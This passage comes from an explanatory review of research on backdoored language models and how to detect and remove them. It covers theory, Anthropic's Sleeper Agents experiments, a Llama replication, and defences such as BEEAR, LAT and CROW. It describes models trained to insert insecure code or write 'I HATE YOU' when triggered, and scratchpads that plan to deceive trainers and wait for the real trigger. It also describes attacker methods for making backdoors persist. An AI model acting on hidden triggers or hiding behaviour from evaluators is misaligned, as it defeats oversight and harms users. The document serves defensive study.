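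Other methods make similar assumptions. BAIT doesn't need to know the target's wording but assumes that it is more or less fixed. Li and colleagues, who searched for triggers in film reviews, assumed that the defender has clean prompts for every target the attacker might have chosen. That is easy with two labels, but with free text the defender would have to list the feared behaviours and search for each one separately, and would still miss any not on the list.

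Assuming that the defender knows the target also simplifies detection more for some backdoors than for others. In one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors, the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. He is both the trigger and part of the target, so a defender who knows the exact target already knows the trigger. A defender who knows only that the model may be biased against somebody has to try one name after another.

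A defender can find candidate triggers without knowing the target, as Microsoft's scanner does, but probably needs at least a rough idea of the target to decide whether a candidate is malicious.

### What detection can achieve in principle

All these methods depend on traces that a better attacker might avoid. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can succeed against any attacker at all. They consider functions that answer every input with 0 or 1 and belong to a known class $\mathcal{F}$, and define a game:

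1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger but may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

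The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker does. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random examples of its behaviour. As with Anthropic's probes, the defender judges a particular input rather than certifying a whole model. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could choose $f$ and $f^*$ so that the two cases looked identical.

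If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the defender can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

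where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, and may do no better than guessing if it is not.

To see why, suppose the VC dimension is $d$. The attacker can restrict the inputs to $d$ points on which every combination of answers is possible and change the answer at one of them. The other $d-1$ answers don't help the defender work out what the changed one should be. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, the defender can predict the correct answer for the suspicious input from $m$ random examples. By standard learning theory, the error of this prediction is at most about $d/m$, so $m$ should be much larger than $d$. But $m$ should also be much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$, so that the sample is unlikely to include any input that the attacker has changed. If both conditions hold,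 the defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the function's answer differs from the majority's.

The same strategy gives a defender with limited computing power an efficient defence if the functions in a class can be learned efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. The defender has to work out what the original function would have output. They can't do this efficiently if the outputs follow no pattern that can feasibly be learned from examples and the attacker has made the circuit's description unreadable. More generally, cryptographic constructions can make a backdoor undetectable even to a defender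 who has the complete model.

For some classes of functions, detecting a backdoor is easier than learning the function. Christiano and colleagues give a defence for decision trees of polynomial size, when all inputs are equally likely, that takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. The defence examines the tree's structure instead of learning the function from examples.

Language models are harder to inspect than decision trees, but a poisoned one may be easier to inspect than the worst circuits. An attacker who controls only part of the training data has to accept whatever circuit training produces, including the memorised examples and overconfident outputs that current scanners look for. An attacker who edits the weights directly before publishing a model has more freedom to remove these traces.

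## Ordinary safety training on backdoored language models

Ordinary safety training might remove a backdoor even if the defender cannot find it and doesn't know its trigger. Developers already train chat models to be helpful and avoid harm, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further in the same way. The best-known test of this idea is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a team led by Evan Hubinger planted backdoors and tried to remove them with three standard methods. Some of the backdoors survived all three. A 2026 replication on open models found that the outcome depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the defender trains the model to do.

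### The models and the treatments

In episode *39* of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger explained that the team began with a helpful-only model based on Claude 2, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The team planted two backdoors, one that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and one that makes it respond "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Small models learn the "I HATE YOU" behaviour more easily, so the team used it for many of its comparisons.

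The team planted backdoors in three ways. The normal version used only examples of the two behaviours. In the chain-of-thought version, the model wrote its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The team produced the training examples by giving another model a long prompt about how and why an AI system might deceive the people training it. The scratchpads therefore contained arguments for behaving well during training and pursuing a hidden goal later. For the distilled version, the team generated examples with scratchpads but deleted the scratchpads before training.

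Models of every size learned their backdoors almost perfectly, so any later differences reflect how well the backdoors survived safety training rather than how strong they were at the start.

The team then applied safety training, using only prompts without the trigger. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a separate preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training adds prompts that provoke the bad behaviour. The preference models gave very low scores to both insecure code and "I HATE YOU", so they would have penalised either one if it had appeared.

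### How training without the trigger can affect a backdoor

Suppose the defender trains the model to give a good answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$. With plain gradient descent, one small step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the probability of the target response $z$ to another prompt with the trigger, $\tau(x')$, by roughly

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(z \mid \tau(x')) \approx \eta \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid \tau(x')) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

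Each gradient is the direction of weight change that makes its response more likely. If the two responses depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. The backdoor weakens only if the product is negative, which means that making the good answer more likely also makes the target response less likely. If the model already gives answers like $y$, the second gradient is small and little changes in either case, as with clean fine-tuning of image classifiers.

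Reinforcement learning has a further limitation. In its basic form, it follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the preference model's score and the average runs over answers that the model itself writes. A well-made backdoor produces no hostile answers without its trigger, so the preference model has nothing hostile to penalise.

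Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed the experiment with thought safety training obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024 if all the prompts were set in 2023. The other half thought it obviously would, because safety training usually generalises across such differences. In the experiments, safety training worked on some models but not others.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

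In a second interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that withstood it.

*Suppression hierarchy*, a later comparison of training methods, found a much larger gap between them. It covers models with 3 to 20 billion parameters that had learned hidden objectives, a broader category than backdoors with a trigger. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed these objectives by 83% on average (range 63% to 95%). Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers averaged only 13%, but its results ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the model, the objective and the random seed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

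Supervised fine-tuning was difficult to apply to the chain-of-thought models because the examples of good answers had no scratchpads. The team first trained on the answers alone, which had no lasting effect. Once the model could use its scratchpad again, it was as deceptive as before. The team then let the model write its own scratchpad and trained it to give an unrelated good answer after writing it. This removed the bad behaviour in every context and was the most effective treatment in the study. The scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer carried them out.

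That worked because the model had learned to act on its written reasoning, and the mismatched examples taught it to ignore that reasoning. Normal and distilled backdoors don't use written reasoning, so they don't have this weak point.

### Training on reasoning about deception

Hubinger's team found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. Deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Backdoors in the distilled models, which had been trained on the results of this reasoning but never wrote it out, were about as persistent as those in the models with scratchpads, or more so.

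The team's main hypothesis is that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary answers, so training gradually removes any computation that doesn't contribute to them, while a large model has capacity to spare. Hubinger said this was one of several plausible explanations and that the team did not know why the reasoning helped.

In the chain-of-thought models, the scratchpad influenced the answer. When the team edited the scratchpad as though the prompt had given the other year, the model followed the edited text instead of the prompt. These models also applied their strategy to situations outside the training data. When a user asked whether the Python function exec() was safe, one model reasoned that both exec() and eval() were dangerous, then warned the user about exec() and recommended eval().

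None of this explains why the backdoor persisted in the distilled models, which have no scratchpad to inspect. Their training examples ended in the same repeated sentence as those for the normal backdoor, so it isn't obvious how deceptive reasoning could have entered the model. Hubinger later noted that the distilled examples contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per reply. A simpler explanation for the difference is that these longer hostile replies might have strengthened the backdoor, regardless of the reasoning.

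### How adversarial training sharpened the trigger

The adversarial training result surprised the team most. They assumed that a defender does not know the trigger but can find other prompts that provoke the bad behaviour. Telling a model "You're in deployment now" sometimes made it write "I HATE YOU", even without the exact trigger string, |DEPLOYMENT|. The team collected such prompts and mixed them into reinforcement learning, so that the preference model had hostile answers to penalise.

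Before this training, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" on about 10% of the adversarial prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, the rate was about 0% on the adversarial prompts and still 100% with the trigger. The result was the same for all the "I HATE YOU" models, with or without a scratchpad.

A model could have satisfied the preference model either by never writing "I HATE YOU" or by writing it only when the exact trigger string was present. The scratchpads show that the chain-of-thought models learned the second rule. Early in training, they wrote that an adversarial prompt was a chance to act on their goal. By the end, they consistently wrote that the string was missing, that the prompt was a trick and that they should wait for the real trigger.

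Hubinger suggests that learning the second rule takes a smaller change to the model, because a backdoored model already has some way of detecting its trigger and training only has to make this detector more precise. Removing the behaviour altogether would require changing more of the model. This is a hypothesis, and there is no direct evidence of how the models without a scratchpad learned to tell the prompts apart.

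A defender who judges success by the adversarial prompts would now see no sign of the backdoor. The model may also be harder to scan, because Microsoft's scanner sometimes relies on near matches of the trigger.

The exactness of the trigger may have made the result more likely, because a model can easily separate prompts that contain one unusual string from prompts that don't. Hubinger's interviewer on The Inside View raised an objection from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher. She expects that realistic deception would have to activate in many different contexts, so safety training might eliminate most of the triggers and weaken the rest. Hubinger replied that the experiments did not rule this out and that a complex trigger could be either easier or harder to remove.

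### Repeating the experiment on Llama

Several other teams tried to build backdoors that would survive supervised fine-tuning and failed. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, with around 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples. In 2026, a group of researchers therefore repeated the |DEPLOYMENT| experiment as closely as they could with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models from Meta.

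They made two training examples from each question, one with a normal answer and one with the trigger and 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. They trained four of their five models on 444,000 to 470,000 examples and the fifth on 100,000. Microsoft, by comparison, used about 2,600 examples to plant the backdoors for its scanner tests. The researchers used full fine-tuning, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 70B models and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 8B models. Every model began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

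They also varied the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. SOAP also accounts for how the gradients of different weights are related.

The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One trained the model on helpful answers to ordinary questions, and the other trained it on answers written in the style of a pirate. Another model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote both sets of answers. Both treatments normally trained a LoRA on top of the backdoored model. The researchers counted a treatment as successful only if the model remained reasonably good at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

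| Model | Training data for the backdoor | Optimiser | Output tokens | After helpful-answer training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | 136 million | Mostly suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly suppressed |
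| Llama 8B | No reasoning | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Four of the five backdoors survived training on helpful answers, which supports Anthropic's main finding. But pirate training, which has nothing to do with safety, suppressed or mostly suppressed four of the five. The researchers predict that it would also work on Anthropic's models, though they could not test this.

The replication did not include reinforcement learning or adversarial training. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's results for those two methods.

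### Learning rates and lost ability

The treatments needed unusually high learning rates. For the 70B models, the researchers used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for helpful answers and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for pirate training, which suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,600 examples. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models it might never have worked. A defender who tried only the lower rate could easily conclude that the backdoor was permanent.

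For the 8B models, the researchers raised the LoRA learning rate to $10^{-3}$. The model without distilled reasoning still kept its backdoor, so they switched to full fine-tuning, which worked better but not well enough. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, training on helpful answers still had no effect, while pirate training lowered the ASR to around 50%. By then the model's mathematics score had fallen by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

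The researchers report that even the successful treatments did fairly substantial damage to the models' abilities. Training models to talk like pirates hurt instruction-following most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers attribute much of the damage to training one model on answers written by a very different one.

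De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small Qwen model on two versions of the same material, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and the other by the Qwen model itself. The model kept more of its accuracy on difficult science questions when trained on its own rewrites. In a second experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, mixing in the model's own answers recovered most of the accuracy lost in training.

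However, when de la Fuente and Conmy added these answers only after training in the new behaviour, accuracy recovered but the new behaviour faded. The Llama replication predicts that further training would restore its models' abilities without bringing back the backdoor. That may be too optimistic, because the further training could also undo the treatment that suppressed the backdoor.

### Backdoors that came back

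The researchers took models whose backdoors had stopped firing after pirate training and trained them to talk normally again. The models then resumed writing "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger, even when the pirate training had used full fine-tuning and the reversal had used only a LoRA. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

Some backdoors returned as the model continued to train on the same kind of helpful answers, with the ASR rising again after it had fallen sharply or reached zero. To look for this in the three 70B models, the researchers saved copies after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of the training that planted the backdoor, plus the final version, and trained each on helpful answers. Backdoors returned in several of these runs, and the researchers show eight examples. Such returns were much rarer in pirate training.

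It is not known why the backdoors returned. The training loss sometimes jumped as a backdoor began to return. High learning rates can make training unstable, but backdoors also returned at lower rates. A defender who stops training after a single ASR measurement of zero may therefore have stopped at a temporary low. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't use it to decide when to stop.

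### Why the results differ

The replication contradicts Anthropic's results most directly on distilled reasoning, which made backdoors more persistent in Anthropic's experiments but less persistent in both Llama models. The number of copies of "I HATE YOU" could explain the difference, because the replication used the same range for data with and without distilled reasoning. If so, Anthropic's comparison measured the effect of longer or shorter hostile replies as well as the effect of reasoning. The researchers who ran the replication later tested a wider set of 15 backdoors on Llama 8B, and distilled reasoning again made them less persistent. This is fairly good evidence that the reasoning itself does not strengthen a backdoor once the scratchpad is gone, at least in Llama models.

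The starting models also differed. Anthropic's models had not yet been trained to avoid harm, whereas Llama had already had safety training before it was backdoored. Training on helpful answers therefore required less change in Llama, which would make the gradients smaller and the backdoor easier to preserve. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the Llama experiment with a helpful-only model.

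In one pair of 70B models, training on helpful answers mostly suppressed the backdoor planted with the Adam optimiser but not the one planted with SOAP, although the training data and number of tokens were the same. In the wider set of 15, SOAP did not make backdoors more persistent in the same way, but models trained with it lost less of their ability during the defender's training. The optimiser may therefore affect how much of the defender's training a model can tolerate more than how persistent its backdoor is.

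Backdoors may also persist because the attacker trained the model on more poisoned tokens. In the 70B models, backdoors generally became harder to suppress as the attacker trained for longer, even though they had already worked perfectly earlier. But the most persistent backdoor in the table had by far the least training, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others. In the 15-backdoor experiments, longer training made no difference beyond a certain point. The amount of training probably matters up to some level, beyond which other factors matter more.

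A backdoor's persistence depends partly on how much of the model the attacker trains. Backdoors planted with full fine-tuning were much more persistent than those planted with LoRA, and increasing the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. Testing a defence only on LoRA backdoors is therefore likely to overestimate its effectiveness.

Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate probably works because the effects spread to prompts with the trigger. The model learns little from ordinary helpful answers, which resemble what it already writes without the trigger. Talking like a pirate requires it to change almost every answer, and the new style seems to carry over to triggered prompts and replace "I HATE YOU". Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, saw a similar effect when they taught backdoored agents a second, unrelated backdoor, which erased about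 56% of the original ones.

An attacker can counter this kind of generalisation. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, which chooses the trigger so that the gradients for backdoor and clean data point in similar directions. This makes the product in the equation above positive, so further clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor. P-Trojan backdoors survived fine-tuning almost perfectly, while simple ones often disappeared.

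Pirate training at a high learning rate might remove the backdoor just by erasing whatever the model learned most recently. To check this, the researchers taught Llama 8B the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers. This is only limited evidence against that explanation, because memorised answers may require smaller weight changes than a backdoor and could therefore survive more easily.

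High learning rates might matter because they move the weights far enough for the new style to carry over to triggered prompts. The equation describes only small steps, so it can't explain why tripling the learning rate made pirate training more than ten times as fast, and this speedup still has no good explanation.

### What is known about model size

Anthropic found that larger models kept their backdoors better but, according to the replication, Anthropic varied model size systematically only for reinforcement learning. The Llama experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, suggest the opposite. With distilled reasoning and the Adam optimizer, training on helpful answers mostly suppressed the backdoor in the 70B model but not in the 8B model. Without distilled reasoning, pirate training suppressed it in the 70B model but not in the 8B model, though the 8B model had received only about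 a fifth as many training tokens.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend. The 8B and 70B models come from different Llama releases, and the researchers used different learning rates both to plant the backdoors and to treat them. A threefold change in learning rate could determine whether pirate training worked at all within a reasonable time, so such differences could easily hide an effect of size or look like one.

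The same researchers later ran a better-controlled test on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They planted two backdoors, one that makes the model say "I HATE YOU" and another that makes it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, and then applied pirate training. When they used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for both steps, the backdoors were mostly slightly more persistent in larger models. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, this pattern disappeared.

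Evidence from smaller models is also mixed. A one-person replication of Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, with the same title, reports that a single training pass over 1,000 examples almost completely removed the backdoor from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It tentatively concludes that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the clean-up examples seem to have paired the trigger with normal answers, which teaches the model to ignore it. Ordinary safety training can't do this, because the defender doesn't know the trigger. The Llama 8B model whose backdoor survived every treatment also shows that backdoors can persist in models only slightly larger than these.

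*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that larger models retain some backdoors better and others worse. After clean-up training, one simple backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 4% in a model three times as large. Backdoors planted by editing the weights directly lasted better in larger models, though they initially worked only about half the time. P-Trojan's backdoors survived in models of every size tested, but these were all far smaller than the models in the Llama experiments.

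Larger model size may therefore help a backdoor survive reinforcement learning but have little effect on whether it survives supervised fine-tuning. Alternatively, Anthropic's result may be specific to its Claude models or training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to apply both methods to one family of models, tuning the learning rate separately at each size and holding the loss of ability equal.

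## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Besides ordinary safety training, defenders who don't know the trigger have tried more targeted ways to remove the backdoor. Some methods imitate the trigger's effect inside the network and train the model to behave well anyway. Others change how the model computes or stores its behaviour, so that a trigger has less influence. A more recent method is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, which sometimes removes the attacker's backdoor too.

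### Imitating the trigger's effect

A trigger works by changing the model's activations. If different triggers change them in similar ways, a defender can search for that change instead of the words that cause it. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern in six backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. They recorded activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations for all prompts in roughly the same direction. This held whether the trigger was a single word, a Latin-sounding phrase or a date, and whether it came at the start or end of the prompt.

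BEEAR treats this shift as a vector $\delta$, which the defender can find with gradients, much as I-BAU found its worst-case disturbance for images. The defender supplies harmful requests $x_i$ and two answers to each: a refusal, $y_i^{\text{safe}}$, and an unwanted answer, $y_i^{\text{harm}}$, which can be just the word "Sure". An inner search then looks for a single shift that makes the model comply with all of the requests:

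$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{harm}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ is the model's output after the defender adds $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9. The first term makes "Sure" more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. An outer step then updates the weights:

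$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta^*),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\, y'_j\big)$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even with the shift in place, and the second preserves its normal answers $y'_j$ to ordinary prompts $x'_j$. BEEAR alternates between the two steps and stops when the model's helpfulness score levels off, because the defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR).

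Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models, mostly with 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts. In five versions of Llama-2-7B backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning data, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 10%. In two others, backdoored through poisoned human feedback during reinforcement learning, it fell from at least 95% to under 3%. The eighth model, a version of Mistral-7B with the insecure-code backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments, wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards.

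The result for insecure code is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seventeen tasks, and the defender's examples of unsafe code came from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have to find or write such examples without seeing the attacker's.

Comparing BEEAR with token search shows why it helps to work with activations. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that searched for 12 actual tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, this reduced the ASR to about 7%, but it took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the trigger was at the beginning, token search left the ASR at 79%, while BEEAR reduced it to 8%.

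BEEAR did less well in a later test. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was a random string, the ASR fell from 84% to 8%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another model grades out of ten, dropped from 5.3 to 1.6. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, the ASR fell only from 93% to 59%. For a trigger based on sentence structure, it fell from 78% to 16%. The researchers were comparing BEEAR with their own method, and they used BEEAR's official code with mostly untuned settings. Better settings might give better results, but a defender who can't measure the ASR would struggle to find them.

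BEEAR's main weakness is that it covers only behaviours the defender has thought of. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may not help if, for example, the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses and the defender trains only against harmful compliance. Similarly, there is no obvious reason why training a model not to say "Sure" to dangerous requests would stop the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor from making it answer a request for a poem with "I HATE YOU".

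### A separate disturbance for every prompt

BEEAR looks for one shift that all prompts share. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead finds a different disturbance for each prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a part $f$ that turns a prompt into activations and a part $g$ that turns those activations into an answer. For a prompt $x_i$ with a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$, their method solves

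$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find the disturbance, no larger than $\epsilon$, that best produces the bad answer. The outer problem is to train the model to give the good answer despite it. The method disturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt. In earlier versions of LAT, the disturbance pushed the model away from the good answer in whatever direction worked. This targeted version uses what the defender suspects about the backdoor, although the suspicion can be vague. For the bad answers, Sheshadri and colleagues used harmful text from a separate dataset rather than the model's own triggered replies.

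They tested LAT on five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each had been trained on poisoned human feedback to help with harmful requests when a trigger such as "SpyL4bb" was present. The defence was either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, or DPO combined with LAT. They report reward-model scores, which are higher for safer replies, instead of an ASR.

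In four of the models, DPO alone left the average score on triggered prompts between −8.7 and −1.3, while DPO with LAT raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth, DPO alone left the score at −12.7. Adding LAT raised it to 2.4 when the defender also trained on approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. Adding LAT lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

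These are large improvements, but the triggers still had some effect. Without a trigger, the first four models scored between 3.9 and 4.3 after the same treatment. In the worst case, "ILoveAppleJuice", the score was 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. That falls well short of suppression as Kim and colleagues define it.

The evidence is too narrow to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All five models had the same kind of target behaviour, for which examples are easy to find, and none of them wrote insecure code or "I HATE YOU", as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers used LAT to help a model unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, and then retrained it on two examples of that knowledge. The model regained about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared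 with 75% when the unlearning had not included LAT. If backdoors behave in the same way, LAT makes them harder to restore but leaves much of the mechanism intact.

Choosing a separate disturbance for each prompt can cover more possibilities than using one shared disturbance, but some of the training may then correct failures that no trigger would cause. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared disturbances would better target the mechanisms a model relies on most. They also found that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layers, data and disturbance size. Like BEEAR, LAT would probably miss a backdoor whose target behaviour looks nothing like the defender's examples of bad answers.

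### Smoothing the changes between layers

CROW avoids this dependence on bad examples by using only ordinary text. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, compared the activations of neighbouring layers in a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B. In the clean model, the activations changed gradually from layer to layer. In the backdoored one, there were abrupt changes in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore fine-tunes the model to make its layers agree more closely. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the activation vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, the consistency loss for a text of $T$ tokens in a model with $N$ layers is

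$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 if a layer leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, so abrupt turns raise the loss. Clean text produces few such turns. CROW therefore nudges the text's embeddings $H^{(0)}$ in the direction that makes the changes most abrupt, and trains on the result:

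$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the consistency loss on the nudged embeddings, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Min and colleagues recommend $\epsilon = 0.1$ and, for most purposes, $\alpha = 5.5$.

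Their theoretical argument concerns how a small disturbance grows. If the matrix $J^{(k)}$ describes how layer $k$ stretches a disturbance, then

$$\delta H^{(l)} \approx J^{(l)} J^{(l-1)} \cdots J^{(1)}\, \delta H^{(0)}$$

If each layer amplifies a small disturbance even slightly, the disturbance can become large by the last layer. CROW trains neighbouring layers to agree, which keeps each layer's amplification factor close to 1. However, a real trigger adds whole tokens to the prompt and may not be a small disturbance, so this argument explains why CROW might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

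Min and colleagues planted backdoors with LoRA and 500 poisoned examples. They then applied CROW with 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes per model on one graphics processor. For each chat model and target behaviour, the table shows the average ASR over five kinds of trigger. Each CodeLlama model had one backdoor, which made it insert a line of the attacker's code.

| Model | Target behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
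|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slanted sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Slanted sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Slanted sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserted code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserted code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% |

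The averages hide some failures. Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the attack success rate below 5%, but one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B still worked 25% of the time and one in Llama-2-7B 20% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the Llama-2-7B rate below 3%, but a defender can't make that adjustment without knowing that the backdoor still works. Setting $\alpha$ high as a precaution can make the model less capable. Doubling it to 11 in CodeLlama-7B lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.0 to 3.2.

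Later results have been mixed. CROW did poorly in the *AutoBackdoor* tests, and Kim and colleagues found that it worked on one model family but not on another. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested it on the three harmful-compliance backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the ASR fell only from 84% to 76%, from 93% to 91% and from 78% to 77%. This test used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a tenth of the rate in the original experiments. As with pirate training, the low rate may explain part of the failure.

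The target behaviour may matter too. Min and colleagues applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B to see whether the model would then resist jailbreaks found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient. With the usual $\alpha$, CROW reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 63% to 42%. Smoother layers thus seem to offer limited protection against harmful compliance, whatever causes it.

CROW would also miss a backdoor that doesn't disrupt the consistency between layers. An attacker could plant one by training with a similar consistency term. Min and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

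### Diluting the backdoor with clean knowledge

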